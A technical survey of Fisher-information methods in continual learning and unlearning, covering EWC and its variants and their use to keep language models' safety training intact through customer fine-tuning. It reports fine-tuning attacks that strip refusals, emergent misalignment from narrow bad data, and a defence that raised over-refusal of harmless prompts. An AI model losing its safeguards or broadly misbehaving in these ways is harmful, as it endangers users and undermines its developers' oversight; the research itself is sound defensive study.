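Influence functions use the inverse of the Fisher information matrix to estimate how different training data would have moved the weights. Continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another, uses the matrix itself to limit how far the weights move. A network that learns one task and then trains only on a second often loses the first skill abruptly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the new training overwrites weights that the first task depends on. Training on both tasks together avoids this but requires the old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalizes changes to the weights, with larger penalties for weights that have larger Fisher entries.

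### Deriving the penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC as an approximation to Bayesian learning. Let D_A and D_B be the data for tasks A and B, independent of each other given the weights θ. By Bayes' rule,

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the total loss on task B. The second, the log posterior after task A, contains all the information from task A, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

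EWC approximates this posterior with a Gaussian. If training on task A ended at a minimum θ_A*, the gradient of −log p(θ | D_A) is zero there, and a Taylor expansion gives

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A*)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A*) + constant,

where H_A is the Hessian. The quadratic shape is reliable only near θ_A*, while training on task B may move the weights a long way.

EWC then replaces H_A with N_A F, where N_A is the number of examples in task A. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, justifies this replacement by assuming near-perfect predictions on task A. The last approximation keeps only the diagonal of F, which misjudges updates that move related weights together, as with the two parameters that affect the output only through their sum. The loss for training on task B becomes

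L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)².

In the derivation, L_B is the total loss on task B and λ equals N_A. In practice, researchers tune λ to balance the old task against the new one.

With the true Fisher, the penalty is λ times the diagonal approximation to ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the weights since task A. This quantity estimates the KL divergence between the old and new models on task A's inputs, so EWC makes sense even without the Bayesian argument. Suppose λ = 1, two weights were at 0 when task A ended, and task B adds a loss of ½(θ − 1)² for each. A weight with a Fisher entry of 100 settles at about 0.01, while one with an entry of 1 settles at 0.5.

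Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, applying a different fixed shuffle to the pixels for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the new tasks properly. EWC did well on both old and new tasks. They also trained a network on ten Atari games, scoring each from 0 to 1, where 1 meant human level or better. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC, but with it the network learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks.

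### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task, one centred on θ_A* and one on θ_B*. Huszár showed that this counts task A twice. The weights θ_B* already reflect task A, because the penalty for task A was part of the loss that they minimize. Repeating the Taylor expansion around θ_B* gives a single penalty,

½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θᵢ − θ*_B,i)²,

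which adds the Fisher entries but is centred only on the latest weights.

A model with one weight, θ, shows the difference. Let the loss be ½θ² on task A and ½(θ − 1)² on task B. Training on A brings θ to 0, and training on B with the penalty then brings it to 0.5. The two losses add up to (θ − 0.5)² plus a constant, which matches Huszár's penalty. The separate penalties add up to (θ − 0.25)² plus a constant. During training on a third task that doesn't depend on θ, they would pull it back to 0.25, undoing half of what the model learned from task B.

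Huszár's version also needs less storage, because it keeps only one running sum of Fisher entries and one set of old weights, regardless of the number of tasks. He notes that tuning λ separately for each task could hide the bias in experiments.

The original form of EWC, with separate penalties, is still in use. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) used it in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again forgot less than ordinary training, but it was less accurate than in the original paper. Over ten tasks with shuffled pixels, it was clearly better than ordinary training only on the first. Double-counting would favour early tasks, but ordinary training also has the most time to forget the first task, so this result does not show that double-counting caused the advantage.

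### What makes a parameter important

Papers on EWC call Fᵢ the importance of a parameter. For example, *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) treats a parameter as important if a small update to it would substantially change the model's predictions. This measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameter, which differs from whether a skill requires it. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) define a weight component's causal importance on an input as the extent to which it cannot be removed without changing the output. They warn that gradient-based scores often approximate causal importance poorly.

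A weight's Fisher entry can be a very poor measure of how much removing the weight would change the model's output. Suppose a model gives the correct answer "yes" a probability of 99.995%, and a single weight of 10 supplies the whole logit. The weight's Fisher entry is only 0.000045, yet setting the weight to zero reduces the probability to 50%. Now suppose another weight has a value of 0.001 and a Fisher entry of 100. Its Fisher entry is two million times larger, but removing it causes a divergence of only about 0.00005 nats.

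Sensitivity is the right measure of importance for small updates, since fine-tuning adjusts weights slightly rather than deleting them. But many small updates can add up to a large one. The Fisher also measures any change in the output distribution, whether the change replaces "hello" with "hi" or a refusal with an answer.

The two measures agree more closely when the Fisher is combined with the size of the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a test that removed individual features from the activations at one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model. Over 303 removals, the quadratic Fisher estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. That estimate used the actual displacement and the full matrix for the activations, whereas EWC uses only a diagonal entry for each weight, and its penalty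 is set before the weights move.

Removing one feature at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two components can produce a skill alone, removing one has no effect, but removing both destroys the skill. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the output to be preserved when any combination of supposedly unimportant components is removed, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. Under this test, two redundant components cannot both count as unimportant.

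Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added noise to the weights of a network that played an Atari game. Noise concentrated on weights with small Fisher entries did less harm than uniform noise, so the entries gave some indication of which weights mattered. But noise confined to directions where the Fisher was zero did as much harm as the concentrated noise, when it should have done none. They concluded that EWC treats some parameters as unimportant with too much certainty.

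Synaptic Intelligence measures a weight's importance by adding up how much its movement reduced the loss during training, and Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) by how strongly the weight affects the size of the output. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that it measures importance correctly.

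### Five ways of computing the Fisher

The original paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher, so programmers have computed it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these methods on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small images into five tasks of two classes each. The network has a separate output layer for each task and is given the task each image belongs to. The table gives the mean final accuracy over 30 random seeds, with its standard error, at the best λ for each method.

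| Method | What it squares | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The gradient for every possible class, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, for 500 examples per task | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled | The gradient for one class drawn from the model | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Empirical | The gradient for the correct class | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 s |
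| Batched empirical | The summed gradient of a batch, for the correct classes | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No EWC | Nothing | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 s |

All five methods prevented much of the forgetting, and the choice among them mattered far less than using EWC at all. The exact Fisher beat the empirical one by 1.6 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so the evidence for a real advantage is moderate. The exact calculation on 500 examples took no longer than the batched one, which supports van de Ven's advice to save computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. (At one point he writes that EWC sets the diagonal entries to zero, but he means the off-diagonal ones.)

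The best λ varied much more than the accuracy. On Split MNIST, an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, every method reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 85% without EWC, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently could therefore give old tasks almost no protection, or so much that the network cannot learn the new task.

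### Why a well-learned skill can get little protection

Consider a weight in the last layer that connects a unit with activation hⱼ to the logit for class k. Its empirical Fisher entry is

Fₖⱼ = E[ (pₖ − yₖ)² hⱼ² ],

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, the factor for that class is ε². This is the same shrinkage that made the empirical Fisher 99 times too small at a probability of 0.99. The better the model has learned an example, the less that example contributes to its own protection.

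A larger λ can compensate if all the Fisher entries shrink by the same factor, but they usually don't. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 on 99 yes-or-no examples and 0.5 on one other. If the logits are equally sensitive to the weights in every example, the 99 well-learned examples supply 0.04% of the total empirical Fisher. They supply 28% of the true Fisher, because an example's contribution to it shrinks in proportion to ε, the probability of the wrong answer, instead of ε².

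Even the true Fisher underestimates the damage from a large change, because the loss is nearly flat around a confident prediction. Moving a logit from 4.6 to 0 lowers a probability from 99% to 50%, and the actual damage is 0.64 nats. The quadratic formula gives 0.10 nats with the true Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical one. The near-perfect predictions that justify replacing the Hessian in the derivation also make the quadratic approximation poor for large changes.

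*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when the Fisher information was computed after convergence, the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The paper instead computes it at the tenth epoch, which measures sensitivity at weights that change as training continues.

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes the same failure in networks with 100% training accuracy. Its remedy is to make the model less confident by multiplying the logits by a number β below 1 while computing importance. *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, a post about the method, reports that β = 0.005 raised EWC's accuracy from 27% to 54% on a version of Split MNIST in which the network must distinguish all ten digits. With that β, a logit gap of 10 becomes 0.05, so the model gives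 the digits nearly equal probabilities on almost every example, and the examples count about equally toward importance.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, present the vanishing gradients as a new finding, although the earlier work had already described them. Their repair, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit zₖ while computing importance:

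p̃ₖ = exp(−zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ), with importance E[ (yₖ − p̃ₖ)² hⱼ² ] for a last-layer weight.

With two classes, the factor becomes p² instead of the empirical Fisher's (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.99, these are 0.98 and 0.0001, respectively.

In one test on CIFAR-100, a network learned 50 classes of images and then another 50 in five groups of ten. Its final accuracy over all 100 classes was 14.6% with EWC, 35.4% with MAS and 50.2% with EWC-DR. In another test, a vision-language model learned four tasks in sequence. With EWC, it had lost 91% of its gain on the second task by the end, compared with 27% with EWC-DR. Accuracy on the first task still fell from 68% to 34% with EWC-DR, and Liu and Chang say they do not intend the method to be state of the art.

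The comparison may exaggerate EWC-DR's improvement over ordinary EWC. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL. Van de Ven lists this software library among those that use the batched empirical Fisher, which can need a far larger λ. Liu and Chang show how accuracy depends on λ for EWC-DR but not for ordinary EWC.

The formula also has a weakness with more than two classes. The reversed probabilities still sum to one, so if the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 0 and −10, nearly all the reversed probability goes to the least likely class. The weights for that class then receive as much protection as those for the correct class. Liu and Chang criticize MAS for the same fault. The penalty also no longer estimates a KL divergence, because the reversed probabilities are not the model's own.

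### Normalizing each example

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, removes the effect of confidence by division. For example n, let rₙ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, which is pₙ − yₙ for a softmax, and let gₙ be the gradient with respect to the weights. Improved EWC (IEWC) replaces the empirical Fisher with

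M = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ / (‖rₙ‖² + τ),

where τ is a small damping term. The size of gₙgₙᵀ is proportional to ‖rₙ‖², so without damping the division leaves only the direction of the output gradient and the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. This works for any differentiable loss, not just classification.

Wiest chose λ on validation data and then compared the methods on held-out data. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and otherwise unusual images that the network learned in ten groups of 20 classes, final accuracy was 64.2% with EWC and 66.2% with IEWC, a gain of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a set of language tasks, neither penalty improved the final score of a 3-billion-parameter model, which was 57.0% with EWC, 56.9% with IEWC and 57.0% with no penalty. Training on all the tasks together gave 63.9%, so there was forgetting to prevent.

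In a separate comparison that picked the best settings using the reported scores, EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below ordinary EWC at 59.8% and IEWC at 63.3%. Selecting settings this way could favour any of the methods, but the result adds to the doubt about how much of EWC-DR's earlier advantage came from the choice of λ.

IEWC's clearest advantage was on mislabelled data. A confident model has large gradients on wrong labels, so mislabelled examples dominate the empirical Fisher. In a small two-class network with 5% of its training labels flipped, these examples supplied 78% of the total empirical Fisher but only 5% of IEWC's matrix. On CIFAR-100 with a quarter of the labels flipped, final accuracy was 28% with EWC, 46% with EWC-DR and 53% with IEWC.

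Damping brings back some of the original problem. Wiest sets τ to a hundredth of the median ‖rₙ‖², so an example whose squared gradient is 10,000 times smaller than the median keeps 1% of its weight. An example that the model fits perfectly gets no protection, because its gradient is zero and has no direction to preserve.

IEWC still reduces the old task to one fixed average, which Wiest notes can hide sensitivity confined to a few inputs. Even with each example normalized, the average dilutes the entry for a weight that matters only on rare inputs, like the weight that affected only French text. Protecting a behaviour that only rare prompts trigger therefore requires computing the matrix on those prompts or counting them much more heavily in the average.

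## Fisher penalties as protection for safety training

Harmful requests make up only a small share of prompts, and developers usually teach a model to refuse them late in training. Customers may then fine-tune the model on other data, which can remove most of the refusals even if that data is harmless.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples until it refused every harmful request in their benchmark. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, rose from 0% to 85.7%. With 10,000 safety examples instead of 256, the rate still reached 59.6%. Fine-tuning also damaged general ability, though less, lowering the 256-example model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 66% to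 52%.

The loss on harmless data contains no term for refusals, so nothing in training opposes a change that weakens them. Some harmless examples also have gradients that resemble those of harmful ones. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance, the attack success rate was 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. The resemblance therefore makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

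Fine-tuning does not seem to erase what the model needs in order to refuse. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting each reply with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced it from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training.

### Safety as the old task

In continual learning terms, safety training is the old task and the customer's data is the new one. EWC uses Fisher information computed on safety data to hold the weights near their values in the safe model. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead treat general skills as the old task and try to stop safety training from overwriting them.

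Batra, Karuturi and colleagues state in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that, under a second-order approximation, an update δ degrades alignment by exactly ½δᵀFδ. This is the usual expansion of the KL divergence, and it is exact only when higher-order terms are ignored. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an identity of the same form for networks with frozen features, but ordinary fine-tuning changes the features.

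Batra and colleagues tested the quadratic formula on LLaMA-3-8B by comparing predicted with actual degradation across 30 tasks, and found an R² of 0.991. This strongly supports the formula at the update sizes they tried, although a wide range of update sizes can produce a high R² even when individual predictions are poor. The diagonal approximation, which EWC uses, had an R² of 0.887 against the full Fisher.

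They also derive a quadratic law for successive adaptations. In the simplest case, ten fine-tuning runs that each move the weights by the same δ cause 100 times the divergence of one run. A provider that compares each new model only with the previous one could therefore miss most of the damage.

### Weight penalties and replay

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC for the case where a company fine-tunes its model on data a customer uploads. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on math problems, sentiment classification or Python code, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself.

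The main alternative to a weight penalty is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the safe model's logits z and penalizes ‖f(x) − z‖², where f(x) are the current logits. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data and penalizes changes to the model's last hidden states on the customer's data. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three benchmarks, followed by the score on the customer's task, both in percent.

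| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC was better than no protection but far worse than DER. On math, most of the damage remained, while on code EWC protected refusals but reduced the task score by more than half. A different λ for each task might have helped, since the right value can vary by orders of magnitude. Two other methods that store safety data did about as well as DER when the customer's data was harmless. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it also protected safety when some of that data was harmful.

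DER's penalty is closely related to a Fisher penalty. For a small update δ, the logits change by about Jδ, where J is their matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights, so the penalty is about δᵀJᵀJδ. The Fisher penalty for the same prompts is δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ. DER therefore keeps the off-diagonal entries that EWC drops, and its penalty does not shrink when the model is confident in its refusals. DER also recalculates the logits throughout training, so its penalty remains accurate when the weights have moved too far for a quadratic approximation. The experiment does not show which of these advantages mattered most.

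EWC is usually recommended because it needs no old data once the Fisher has been computed. That matters little to a company that did the safety training itself and still has the data. DER stored only 250 safety examples for the math and sentiment tasks and 500 for code. In a test with partly harmful data, storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

In that harder setting, a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. The attack success rate was between 77% and 87% after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 2% and 6% with DER. When 30% of the math data was harmful, the rate with DER was still only 4.8%. LwF seemed to do as well as DER with 10% harmful data, but its attack success rates on all three tasks are identical to those for clean data, which suggests a copying error. With 20% harmful data, LwF's rate was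 55.6%.

DER also made the model more cautious. It refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on the partly harmful data or on the study's other two model families, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, so their conclusion that continual learning methods work across models and under attack does not cover Fisher penalties. There is also reason to expect EWC to do worse on harmful data. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* points out that EWC implicitly assumes that some set of weights is optimal for both tasks. No such set exists if one task is to refuse a request and the other is to comply with it.

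### Penalties on outputs and features

Researchers have also tried penalties against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data can make a model misbehave broadly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence penalized KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and another penalized changes to activations at every fifth layer. A third mixed in 5% extra data, chosen because misaligned models predicted it much less accurately than the original model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

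| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Output penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Feature penalty | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Selected extra data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are large. For small updates, the output penalty equals a full-matrix Fisher penalty computed on the fine-tuning data. This choice of inputs is its weakness, because it penalizes changes to the outputs that the customer wants to change. On algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the output penalty kept accuracy at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty did not hurt performance.

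Computing the penalty on safety prompts would leave the way the model does algebra free to change. *Selective Generalization* compares several methods, including a KL penalty of this kind computed on alignment data.

The feature penalty measures plain Euclidean distance, so it penalizes a change in activations that has no effect on the output as much as an equally large change that turns a refusal into an answer. This may explain why it did so little here, although LwF's similar penalty protected refusals well on harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues did not test EWC or any other penalty on weights.

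### Choosing which directions to protect

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, apply a Fisher penalty to only part of each LoRA update. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, projects the update onto the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix with the largest eigenvalues. They call this part alignment-critical and penalize its squared Fisher length. Further terms restrain the rest of the update and discourage overlap between the two parts. On Llama 3, they report up to 50% less loss of safety than with ordinary fine-tuning.

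The Fisher term may not protect safety in particular. Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix as the average outer product of gradients of the task loss, so its largest eigenvalues mark the directions that matter most to the new task. They found that moving along these directions reduced refusals, but penalizing that movement also slows learning in general, and a smaller update would probably do less damage in any direction. Their main ablation adds the components one at a time but measures accuracy on language tasks, so it cannot show how much the Fisher term contributed to safety. A fairer test would compare the Fisher penalty with an equally strong penalty on random directions, and with one that uses a Fisher matrix computed from refusals.

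### The alignment instability condition

If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. A random direction among a billion weights has, on average, only a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given 100-dimensional subspace. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can start out this way and still bend towards the sensitive directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the safe model's weights θ*, let K be the Hessian of that loss, and let F be the Fisher on safety data. Their alignment instability condition has three premises:

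1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε. The eigenvectors of the large ones span the sensitive subspace.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* The gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. If P is the projection onto it, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. *Curvature coupling.* As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at a minimum rate: ‖F^½PKg‖ ≥ γ.

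For gradient descent with very small steps, the weights after training time t are

θ(t) = θ* − tg + ½t²Kg + terms of third order and higher.

Under the second premise, the linear term is nearly harmless. Under the third, the quadratic term has a Fisher length of at least ½γt² in the sensitive subspace. Half the square of that length is γ²t⁴/8, so Springer and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence on safety data grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

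A model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −a + kab, and refusals depend only on b, whose Fisher entry is f. Training starts with both weights at zero, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so only a changes at first. As a grows, the gradient for b becomes ka, and b starts to fall. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about −½kt². The divergence is then ½fb² = fk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

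This bound applies only under the three premises, and even then the proof has a gap. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so the terms that the quadratic formula omits can be as large as a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The proof subtracts a term of order t³ and then drops it.

### A sensitive subspace that moves

The Fisher changes as the weights change, so directions that are harmless at the start of fine-tuning can become sensitive later. In the two-weight model, suppose that refusals depend on b + ca² instead of b alone. At the start, b is still the only sensitive direction, and all three premises still hold. But as a grows, the sensitive direction turns towards a. Along the same fine-tuning path,

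b + ca² ≈ (c − ½k)t².

If c = ½k, the two effects cancel, so there is no fourth-power damage despite the coupling. If c = −½k, the damage is four times as large as with a fixed subspace. If k = 0, there is no coupling, but the damage can still grow as t⁴.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues account for the subspace's rotation by subtracting ρt² from the lower bound of ½γt², where ρ reflects how fast the subspace rotates. The resulting bound is positive only if γ > 2ρ, but they state the condition as γ > ρ and do not measure either quantity.

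The example also shows how a Fisher penalty can fail. EWC computes its matrix once, at the start, when the entry for a is zero, so the penalty leaves a free to move and the refusals change through ca². A method that removes the b component from every gradient has the same problem. Replay avoids this problem because the stored prompts reveal the change in the refusals as soon as it happens. Springer and colleagues also argue that protection must track the sensitive subspace as it moves.

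### Testing the condition

The experiments of Springer and colleagues bear mainly on the first premise. They computed gradients on 100 safe completions, projected each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell off sharply. But with one gradient per completion, the matrix's rank cannot exceed 100, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero for any model, and only the decline within the first 100 is informative.

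Guo and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared safety with another skill using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. The limit on rank was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference might come from wording, since refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do.

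Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the projected change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix at the start of fine-tuning. The score applies a fixed matrix to the finished update, so it does not test whether training bends towards the sensitive subspace or whether that subspace moves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

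In full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated bad financial and medical advice from ordinary data. It failed on the dataset closest to the puzzle the theory addresses, a set of 100 harmless Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety. Training on these examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but their overlap score did not stand out from those of ordinary datasets.

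With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher does not describe, or that its restricted updates make curvature coupling more important. Both explanations are plausible but untested. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or math problems also left LLaMA's harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below its starting value, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that degradation is unavoidable.

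Springer and colleagues do not directly test coupling or fourth-power growth in the main experiments or the appendices. They describe the necessary curvature calculation as computationally prohibitive, but γ requires only the product Kg and the dot products of Kg's sensitive component with the safety gradients, not the whole Hessian. Computing Kg takes about as much computation as a few gradients. To test the growth rate, a researcher could save many early checkpoints and plot the KL divergence on harmful prompts against training time on log-log axes. Fourth-power growth would give a slope of 4, while a gradient that overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start would give a slope of 2.

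### How fine-tuning changes the safety Fisher

Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher before and after each stage of training, which gives some evidence that it changes. Safety training reduced its largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the final layer's MLP output projection rose 11.2-fold. For science questions, it changed by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a pathway near the output that makes the model refuse a request it has recognized as harmful.

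Their use of the empirical Fisher, with refusals as the labels, could by itself produce part of the pattern. In a yes-or-no model, raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% reduces the empirical Fisher for the logit 100-fold but the true Fisher only about 9-fold. A later fall to 96.7% raises the empirical Fisher 11-fold and the true Fisher about 3-fold. But a change in confidence alone would affect all layers, and the middle layers continued to flatten during fine-tuning, so the concentration of the change near the output is still informative.

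Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This is weak evidence that the final layer is responsible. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that state, which also carries the results of every earlier layer, so one would expect a figure near 100% wherever the damage occurred.

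If the true Fisher follows the same pattern, adjusting λ cannot fix EWC. A larger λ can make up for a uniform 100-fold reduction in the Fisher, but it cannot account for sensitivity that appears only during fine-tuning and mostly in one layer. Recomputing the Fisher during training would help, but this requires safety prompts throughout fine-tuning, and a developer who has those can use replay instead.

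## Removing knowledge with Fisher-based updates

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove some of its knowledge, or the effects of some of its training data, without retraining from scratch. Developers might use it to delete someone's personal details, copyrighted text or information that could help to build a weapon. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Unlearning has to change the outputs on the forget set a lot while changing those on the retain set very little, whereas a penalty that protects safety training only has to limit change.

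### Three goals

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, distinguish three goals:

1. *Output suppression*: the model becomes unlikely to produce outputs like those in the forget set.
2. *Approximate retraining*: the model behaves like one trained without the forget set.
3. *Robustness*: further training does not easily bring the removed behaviour back.

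Suppressing a model's outputs can conflict with matching a retrained model, because models often get unseen examples right. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained an image classifier without 100 of its usual training images, and it misclassified only 19% of them. A method that makes a model misclassify all 100 has suppressed the outputs, but the model now makes more errors on those images than the retrained one. The unusual errors may even help an attacker identify the removed images. Retraining does not guarantee suppression either, since a model retrained without a hazardous document might still infer its contents from other sources.

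Any capable model can learn the forget set if someone trains it on that data, so a fair test of robustness is whether the unlearned model relearns the material faster than a model never trained on it would learn it.

### Adding noise

Golatkar and colleagues tried to approximate retraining without the forget set closely enough that someone inspecting the weights could not tell whether training had included it. If the losses are quadratic and training has converged, a single Newton step achieves this by moving the weights to the minimum of the retain-set loss. The step multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, and they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher. They found a diagonal Fisher too inaccurate for the step, so they skipped it and used the Fisher only to set how much random noise to add to the weights.

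For one weight, let F be its Fisher entry on the retain set, and let σₕ² be the expected squared distance from its value in a retrained model. Noise with variance σ² raises the retain-set loss by about ½Fσ². It also hides the distance, leaving at most σₕ²/(2σ²) nats of information about the forget set. If λ is the price of each remaining nat, the total cost is lowest when

σ = (λσₕ²/F)^¼.

The noise therefore scales with the fourth root of the inverse Fisher. A weight with a Fisher entry of 10,000 gets a tenth as much noise as a weight with an entry of 1.

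On the 100 images, the noise raised the error from 0% to 23%, close to the retrained model's 19%. It also raised the error on new images from 14% to 20%. The noisy network took longer to relearn the 100 images than networks that had unlearned them through random labels or gradient ascent, which trains towards a higher loss. This suggests that the noise removed more information about them than those methods.

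The theoretical guarantee was much weaker. The method's upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,000 nats for the 100 images. This bound rules out almost nothing, because knowing whether one particular image was in the training set takes at most 0.7 nats.

### Selecting weights by relative importance

Noise changes every weight. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, change only the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. They compute one diagonal Fisher entry on the forget set, F_f, and another on all the training data, F_D. If F_f is more than α times F_D, they multiply the weight by

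min( λF_D / F_f, 1 ).

"Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening" introduces a method that shrinks weights whose Fisher information is much larger on the forget set, the data to be removed, than on the full training set. With the scaling parameter λ set to 1, a weight whose Fisher value is 50 times as large on the forget set shrinks to 2% of its original value. The Fisher values for the full training set need computing only once, so a developer can then discard the training data. Like Golatkar and colleagues, the paper treats retraining without the forget set as the ideal. It tests how close the method comes by measuring accuracy and by running attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data.

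The threshold α depends on the size of the forget set. If the forget set makes up a fraction p of the training data, F_D is at least pF_f, so the ratio F_f/F_D cannot exceed 1/p. When the forget set is 5% of the data, any α of 20 or more selects no parameters.

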